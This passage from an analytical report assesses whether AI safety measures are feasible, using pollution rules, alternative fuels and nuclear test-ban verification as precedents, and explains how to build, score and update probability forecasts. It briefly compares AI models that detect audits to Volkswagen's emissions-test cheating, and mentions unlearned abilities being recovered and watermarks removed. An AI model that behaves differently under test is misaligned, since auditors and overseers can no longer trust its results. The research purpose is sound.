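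Innovation explains many of the real overestimates. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide from power plants ran as high as $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Scrubbers, which clean the exhaust, removed about 95% of the sulphur dioxide instead of the expected 80–85%, and plants found that they could burn much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had assumed. When regulators set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers took simple precautions and had to destroy only three cows.

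Other overestimates came from the way agencies work. They often soften a rule late in the process without redoing the cost estimate, and some estimate the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one. Industry also complains loudly when an estimate is too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to object when one is too high.

Later reviews found a weaker pattern. The White House budget office reported in 2005 that, of 40 rules with comparable figures, agencies had overestimated the cost of 16, underestimated 12 and got 12 about right. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, disputes that such counts show any bias. If nine rules cost $70 million each and a tenth costs $370 million, a forecast of $100 million for each is too high nine times out of ten but right on average. Simpson, an economist at EPA, therefore fitted a line to the forecast and actual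 costs of 18 rules. Its slope was 0.95, close enough to 1 that the forecasts might have been unbiased. With 18 rules, only one of them from EPA, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. The individual errors were still very large, with one rule costing almost five times its forecast and another less than a tenth.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, call the earlier evidence that costs were overestimated "largely suggestive". They reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that, for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the agency had expected. This finding may be more useful for judging feasibility claims, because showing that one technique will fail doesn't show that the goal is out of reach.

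Industry's own forecasts were worse. Simpson describes a 1997 review of 12 rules in which every industry forecast was too high, 11 of them by more than double. The construction trade group AGC disputes this pattern, writing in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that in its experience EPA consistently underestimates costs. Regulators have also misjudged benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, case studies by the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules or requirements and underestimated those of six.

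In these samples, between 11% (three of 28) and 30% (12 of 40) of rules cost clearly more than their agencies forecast. The samples probably aren't typical, because researchers chose rules with good data. They also couldn't include rules that agencies abandoned as too expensive, and the doubters may have been right most often about those.

### Car exhaust and refrigerants

In 1970, Congress required a 90% cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by the 1975 model year. No available technology could do this. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the law probably the most famous American example of technology-forcing regulation, which sets a goal that existing technology can't meet and leaves industry to find a way.

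The doubters had good evidence. In January 1972, the National Academy of Sciences found that the necessary technology "is not available at this time", although it thought the larger manufacturers might meet the limits under certain conditions. Carmakers and their suppliers gave EPA data on 500 test cars. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit noted that only one met the limits and that none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. A General Motors vice president told Congress that fitting catalytic converters to every 1975 model could conceivably stop the company's production completely, according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings.

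EPA refused to delay the standards, but the court made it reconsider. Its second decision, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), gave carmakers another year and set interim limits. The limits for California were strict enough to require catalytic converters, so that manufacturers would learn to mass-produce them for about a tenth of the market.

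| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limit originally due in 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Carmakers introduced catalytic converters in 1975 without stopping production, but the full emission limits took longer to meet. Further delays pushed the hydrocarbon limit back to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and Congress eased the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, *Innovation and Technology Policy*, 2007). New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. Today's new cars are roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models.

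On the scale used for the AI measures, Congress's claim was borne out in a weaker form, six years late and with one limit relaxed. Carmakers who said the limits were impossible were wrong. Those who said 1975 was too soon may have been right, but nobody can be sure because of the delays.

The same industry resisted a second technology-forcing rule more successfully. In 1970, the government, with airbags in mind, ordered carmakers to provide automatic protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso report that the safety programme missed its goals. One explanation they discuss is that the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while EPA needed Congress to do so. They think this leaves out how much harder airbags may have been to develop. Either way, meeting one difficult standard is weak evidence that an industry will meet the next.

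Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer, were easier to replace than expected. When the EPA first estimated the cost of limiting them, in 1986, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute HFC-134a. By the early 1990s, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. In January 1990, the chemical company DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", as the Cry Wolf Project records. Governments agreed in November 1992 to end production even earlier, on 1 January 1996. Factories for the substitutes were already running and expanding, according to Chemical and Engineering News' *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*.

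But the early forecasts may have been reasonable for an immediate ban. Harrington and colleagues point out that companies used the two years EPA spent drafting the rule to look for alternatives, so costs fell partly because of the delay.

### Electric cars and ethanol

Technology-forcing has also failed. In 1990, California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there in 1998 emission-free, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, this meant battery cars. In 1996, with batteries still heavy, expensive and limited in range, the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. It kept the 10% quota but later let carmakers meet most of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Battery cars didn't reach 10% of California's new-car sales until about 2022, 19 years late, and they used lithium-ion batteries, which no company was selling when the state set the quotas.

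The US plan for cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the woody parts of plants instead of corn kernels, did worse. In 2006, President George W. Bush set a goal of making the fuel "practical and competitive within six years", and a 2007 law set annual quotas for cellulosic fuels.

| Year | Quota in the 2007 law (million gallons) | Actual supply (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 0 |
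| 2011 | 250 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | about 0.8 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | over 600, nearly all of it biogas |

The law made EPA lower each year's quota to what it expected producers to supply. Even these forecasts, about six million gallons a year for 2010 and 2011, were far too high. In 2013, a federal court threw out the forecast for 2012 because EPA had deliberately leaned towards optimism to encourage the industry. The 2022 figure looks better only because EPA decided in 2014 that gas from landfills and similar sources could count, and hardly any of the 2022 fuel was the ethanol that Congress had in mind.

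The failures, like the successes, started with working prototypes, since battery cars and small cellulosic plants existed before the quotas did. They differed in the work that remained. Catalytic converters already cleaned exhaust, and engineers had to make them durable and produce them in large numbers, but could add them to cars that people were buying anyway. Battery cars and cellulosic ethanol had to become several times better or cheaper before they could compete, and a legal deadline couldn't ensure that they would.

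### Hearing a hidden nuclear test

Unlike these cases, nuclear test bans involve concealment, because a government that wants to test a weapon secretly has good reason to disguise the explosion.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They concluded that about 180 listening posts could detect and identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more (a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb), if inspectors could also visit suspicious sites. They based this estimate largely on one small American test. More tests in Nevada that autumn produced weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed, and American officials soon put the limit for the same network closer to 20 kilotons.

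In 1959, Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND calculated that a country could hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This would muffle its seismic signal by a factor of about 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one kiloton. The United States tried this on a small scale in 1966, in a salt cavity left by an earlier test in Mississippi. The signal shrank by a factor of about 70, much less than the theory had suggested.

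Verification remained in dispute, and the 1963 test-ban treaty excluded underground tests. Monitoring kept improving, with better instruments, more stations and computers that could compare the stations' records. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that the network planned under the 1996 test-ban treaty could detect and identify explosions of 0.1 kilotons, a fiftieth of the 1958 figure, in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. More than 20 of the network's stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of under a kiloton.

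Muffling by a factor of 70 could in theory hide a seven-kiloton explosion from a network that can detect 0.1 kilotons. The panel thought a cheating country couldn't count on hiding more than one or two kilotons, because the cavity would have to be dug in secret, survive the explosion and leak no radioactive gas. The 1958 claim was therefore too optimistic at the time but too cautious 40 years later. Sceptics were right that cheating was possible but overestimated how much it could hide. Despite better detection, the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification.

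### Which lessons apply to AI

The pollution record is most relevant to AI measures that nobody is trying to defeat, such as filtering training data or proving that a library won't crash. Carmakers and other doubters judged whether a goal was feasible by the methods they knew, much like the people who raised the four overturned doubts about AI measures. The ethanol quota shows that supporters can be just as wrong when a plan depends on a large fall in cost.

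Pollution control is a poor guide to the feasibility of watermarks, unlearning and weight security because people may try to get around those measures, while sulphur dioxide can't adapt to a scrubber. The companies that emit pollution can adapt, though. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce emissions only during the test. The standard was achievable and the test equipment worked, but the results didn't show how much the cars emitted on the road. Auditors of AI models have the same problem with models that can detect a test.

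Nuclear testing is a closer parallel to AI, but it favours inspectors more than most AI measures do. A government can't practise hiding nuclear explosions without setting some off and risking detection each time, whereas someone with an open-weight model can practise in private. Chip smugglers are somewhere in between. One test ban also can't provide a base rate for measures that opponents try to defeat, so estimates for those have to rest mainly on attacks that people have actually tried.

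AI also changes much faster than the technologies in these older cases. Carmakers took 11 years to meet the limits of 1970, and the cars they sold at the end still had the same basic kind of petrol engine. OpenAI was just being founded 11 years before December 2026. An AI safety measure that arrives six years late, as clean cars did, may be designed for systems that nobody uses any more.

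## How to make, score and revise a feasibility estimate

The record of AI safety measures is too short to give a base rate, so people who need to know whether a measure can work usually ask experts. But few surveys include questions whose answers could be checked against later events.

### What surveys have asked

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They could answer "not feasible" instead if they thought the science was too immature for anyone to implement the measure robustly.

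No more than 9% of the experts answered "not feasible" for any measure. Uuk and colleagues reported everyone who gave another answer as considering the measure feasible. That share was 99% for whistleblower protections and for risk assessments before release, and 98% for outside audits. The measures most often called "not feasible" were identity checks on users (9%), unlearning (8%) and sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough (7%). Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, so the seven or so experts who doubted identity checks probably had a reason other than immature science.

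No later event could show whether these ratings were right. The question gave no date, attacker or test, and respondents had to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. The ratings therefore don't cover whether a measure would be adopted. Deeb and Roger's retraining results, published two months after the survey, don't contradict the 92% who accepted unlearning as feasible, because they weren't asked what unlearning should withstand. The percentages are the share of experts who called a measure feasible, not its chance of working. If every expert thought a measure had a 55% chance of working, all of them might call it feasible.

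The written comments were more specific, although only 24 experts commented on feasibility. Some correctly warned that people could recover abilities that a model had unlearned. Others expected that filtering training data would take a lot of labour and might weaken the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering a year later and found neither problem, at least for models of moderate size.

The earlier *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 51 experts whether companies should adopt each of 50 practices, but not whether they could. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice. Security good enough to defend against nation states ranked 25th. A year later, RAND judged that its own highest security level, which has a similar aim, was impossible to reach at the time.

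The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The 272 participants put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5%, or about 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was, and suggested a separate Delphi study on those questions.

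### Forecasts that come closer

Some panels have put probabilities on what a safeguard would achieve. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from experts in biology and biosecurity and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of the 46 experts. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. These are estimates of how much the safeguards would help once in place, not of how likely they are to work or be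 adopted.

Other forecasts cover only adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that closed in June 2026. The median expert saw a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Polymarket, a betting site, takes bets on whether a law requiring location checks on exported chips will be in force by 31 December 2026. In April, Struct's *Will Export-control chip security become law this year?* listed seven traders and $46 in bets. Orrery, a site that tracks the market, showed the price moving between 36 and 61 cents within days. A contract pays $1 if the law is in force by the deadline, so these prices correspond to chances of 36% and 61%. But with so little money bet, a single trader could have caused the swings.

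*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method that could fill the gap. The method splits the argument that a system is safe into separate claims, and a Delphi-style panel puts a probability on each. One such claim is that the developer will take the system offline within a day if the main safety claim stops being true.

### Splitting the question

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which divided a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Three parts are usually enough for a feasibility estimate: whether the measure works in tests, whether it withstands a named opponent, and whether the people who would have to use it will do so by a set date.

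Location checks on AI chips can serve as an example. The probabilities here are illustrative, not a forecast.

- **Works in tests:** by the end of 2027, an outside laboratory finds that timed messages place at least 95% of 1,000 cooperating chips in the right country. Probability: 90%.
- **Withstands a named opponent:** if so, a hired team with $10 million and a year to study the chips can get no more than a fifth of relocated chips past the check by the end of 2028. Probability: 25%.
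- **Comes into use:** if both of these happen, the US Commerce Department requires the check for most exported AI chips by the end of 2029. Probability: 50%.

The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 11%.

The 50% has to be the chance that the department requires the check if the check has already passed both tests. Suppose the department would still require it 30% of the time if the hired team defeated it. The overall chance of a requirement after a good laboratory result is then 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 35%. Someone who multiplied by 35% instead of 50% would get a final estimate of 8% instead of 11%. The same numbers give a 20% chance (0.9 × 0.75 × 0.3) that the department requires a check that smugglers can defeat, almost twice the chance of complete success.

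Three sceptics could all say "chip location checks won't work" and disagree about nearly everything else.

| Who is estimating | Works in tests | Withstands the team | Comes into use | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative estimate | 90% | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| An engineer who thinks network delays will hide the signal | 5% | 25% | 50% | 0.6% |
| An investigator who thinks smugglers will extract the keys | 90% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
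| A lobbyist who thinks the government will back down | 90% | 25% | 5% | 1% |

A good laboratory result would refute the engineer's argument but barely affect the other two. If all three people had said only "2%", nobody could tell which of them should change their mind in response to the result.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success give only 35% overall, so an estimator who keeps adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely. The product also leaves out other ways to reach the same goal. If inspections or another technique had a 5% chance of working when timed messages failed, the overall chance of success would rise from 11% to about 16%. Companies often find such alternatives, as they did with most of the American pollution rules that economists later reviewed.

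### Starting from a short record

The 90% and 25% in the example are based on the tally of past claims. None of the nine settled claims of technical feasibility was overturned, but both settled claims of robustness were. Taken literally, these results would mean chances of 100% and 0%, but there are too few cases to justify either figure.

Laplace's rule gives a more cautious starting point. If k of n past attempts succeeded, it puts the next one's chance of success at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes in nine attempts give 10/11, or 91%. No successes in two attempts give 1/4, or 25%. With no attempts, the rule gives 1/2. The rule follows from assuming that, before any attempts, every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

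The 25% is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the true success rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2% and 63%. One more success would raise the estimate from 25% to 40%. For technical feasibility, the corresponding range is 74% to 99%.

Laplace's rule also treats all past attempts as alike. Both failures under attack involved safeguards inside language models. Those safeguards are much easier to attack repeatedly than a location check, so 25% may be too low for chips. An estimator who raises the estimate should record both numbers and the reason, so that others can later see whether the adjustment helped.

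### Scoring the estimate

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.98², or about 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If the event doesn't happen, the 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 30% forecast scores 0.09.

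Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 30%, and 0.29 if they state 2% to sound decisive.

Confident forecasts about AI have already scored badly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology.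 The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. Raising every estimate would therefore have improved some forecasts and made others worse.

A few scores are weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose one person gives each of ten proposed measures a 2% chance of working, another gives each a 10% chance, and one of the ten works. Their average scores are 0.096 and 0.090, slightly better for the second person. If one in twenty works, the averages are 0.048 and 0.050, slightly better for the first. Reliably telling which of the two is better would take dozens of settled forecasts.

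In the chip example, each part should get its own score. If the check fails in the laboratory, the estimate for the hired team gets no score, because it applied only if the check passed.

### What should change an estimate, and by how much

New evidence should move an estimate according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation uses odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3.

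Suppose an estimator puts the chance that a check can withstand smugglers at 25%. A check that can withstand them would pass a hired team's preliminary test 90% of the time, and a weaker check would pass 20% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5, and raises the estimate to 60%. A failure multiplies them by 10/80 and lowers it to 4%. The chance of a pass is 37.5%, so the two revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 25%. An estimator who expects the test to raise the estimate on average should raise it before the test.

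The multipliers below are also illustrative.

| Evidence | Part it changes | Odds multiplied by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working prototype | Works in tests | 5 | 60% to 88% |
| The maker's own attack test, passed | Withstands an opponent | 1.5 | 25% to 33% |
| An independent attack test, passed | Withstands an opponent | 4.5 | 25% to 60% |
| An independent attack test, failed | Withstands an opponent | 1/8 | 25% to 4% |
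| A law with a date | Comes into use | 3 | 50% to 75% |
| A large fall in cost | Comes into use | 1.5 | 50% to 60% |
| An impossibility proof that fits the claim | Withstands an opponent | 1/33 | 25% to 1% |
| A speaker's change of interest | None directly | 1 | No change |

The maker's own test counts for less than an independent one because makers tend to try too few attacks, as happened with unlearning. A law would make adoption much more likely but not certain, since the Chip Security Act, for example, would let the Commerce Department choose other methods. If the check passed the independent test and Congress also passed a law, the overall estimate in the example would rise from 11% to about 40%.

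A drop in the effort required matters most if effort was the main obstacle, as it was for formal proof. It can also help people trying to defeat a safety measure, as easier paraphrasing helped them remove watermarks, so an estimator should ask whose work has become easier.

The large multiplier is appropriate for an impossibility proof only if the proof's assumptions match the claim. *Watermarks in the Sand* should reduce almost to zero the estimated chance of building a watermark that no capable attacker can remove, but it should hardly affect an estimate of whether a watermark will catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

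When a speaker's interests change, their statements about a measure become stronger or weaker evidence, even though the measure is the same. A campaigner for chip tracking would probably call it feasible whether or not it was, so their saying so should barely move the estimate. The same statement from a chip maker that opposes tracking is much stronger evidence. If the chip maker starts selling tracking software, its praise for tracking should count for less from then on.

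### Fixing dates and conditions in advance

Forecasters can state these revisions before the evidence arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs* describes a trial of whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic after seeing the result. They also said they would double those estimates if a repeat of the trial found that the models improved performance fivefold. A forecaster who later saw such a result and didn't change their estimate would have to explain why.

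*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying reviews to observable events, such as AI carrying out more than half of AI research. It also warns that yearly reviews may be too slow if AI advances quickly.

For the chip example, a panel could review its estimate every six months from July 2027, and also within two weeks of any of these events:

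- Congress passes or rejects a law on location checks.
- An outside group publishes an attack test.
- Someone shows that they can extract a chip's secret key.
- The Commerce Department chooses a method other than timed messages.

The panel should keep every old estimate and score the ones it made on the scheduled dates. Otherwise, a forecaster could earn an excellent score by waiting until the answer was nearly certain.

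The panel also has to decide beforehand what counts as success. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey on government restrictions closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this, because the models were already public and the question concerned a system's first release. Many people would have called it a government restriction, so without a written rule the forecasters could have disagreed about whether it counted. Deadlines can produce similar near misses. Polymarket's question about a chip law will resolve as "no" if the president signs the law on 1 January 2027, just after the deadline.

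### Whether experts can put numbers on new technology

The evidence gives some reason to doubt forecasts about AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no proven record as forecasters, and that the lack of past cases makes it hard to calibrate estimates of new risks. Sarma and colleagues find that the field as a whole lacks forecasts with known outcomes. In the epidemic study, most participants didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

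Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did better than individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters who did well on short-term questions held no consistent view of the long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting next year's measures may be only weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates for 2050 are accurate.

A legislator who declines to put a number on a measure's chance of working still has to decide whether to require it, and either decision treats that chance as high enough or too low. The legislator can see how little anyone knows from an estimate of 25% with a range of 2% to 63%, but not from the word "feasible". Taking the median of many estimates also helps. In the tournament, the median was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. Experts and superforecasters scored about equally well overall, but experts did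 better on AI progress and superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, so a panel should include both.

### Estimates as bargaining positions

A company that expects a measure to be required and expensive has a reason to call it infeasible, especially if the law requires only what is technically feasible. Supporters have a reason to make optimistic estimates, as EPA deliberately did in its ethanol forecast.

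The Brier score is too weak to prevent deliberate misreporting. A forecaster who believes 30% but says 2% can expect to lose only 0.08 points, too little to deter a company that could save millions. A small public betting market doesn't solve the problem either. In the one on chip checks, a campaigner could move the price in their favour with a few dollars.

Anonymous answers remove some of the pressure, and using the median limits how far one person can shift the result. If 15 people give estimates spread between 10% and 50%, one of them can drop from 30% to 2% and barely move the median. The median offers little protection if most of the panel shares an interest, so organisers should also report separate medians for company staff, campaigners and people with no stake. This requires enough people in each group. In Uuk and colleagues' survey, for example, only 7.9% of respondents, or about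 six people, worked in industry.

### Low estimates that stop research

If funders read that a safeguard has a 2% chance of working, they may decline to pay for the research, and the safeguard then fails because nobody tried to build it. The forecaster gets an almost perfect score even though the forecast helped cause the failure. Sarma and colleagues list this effect among the main problems of forecasting AI.

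Asking for two estimates, one with further funding and one without, would show how much a forecast depends on money. A panel might give a tamper-resistant safeguard a 2% chance of success by 2029 if nobody funds further work, and 15% if someone spends $5 million on it. If nobody provides the money, the 15% estimate isn't scored, and nobody can cite the lack of progress as evidence that the safeguard was impossible.

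A low estimate can also be a good reason to fund research. A $2 million project with a 5% chance of preventing $100 million in damage is worth $5 million on average. Laboratory research can help when the estimate is low because the measure fails in tests or under attack, but if the obstacle is that no government will require the measure, the money would do more good elsewhere.

High estimates can do damage too. A developer who believes that a safeguard is 90% likely to withstand attack may release a model's weights, which can't be recalled if the estimate is later revised. The developer should wait for an independent attack test before releasing them, even if the safeguard has worked in every test so far.
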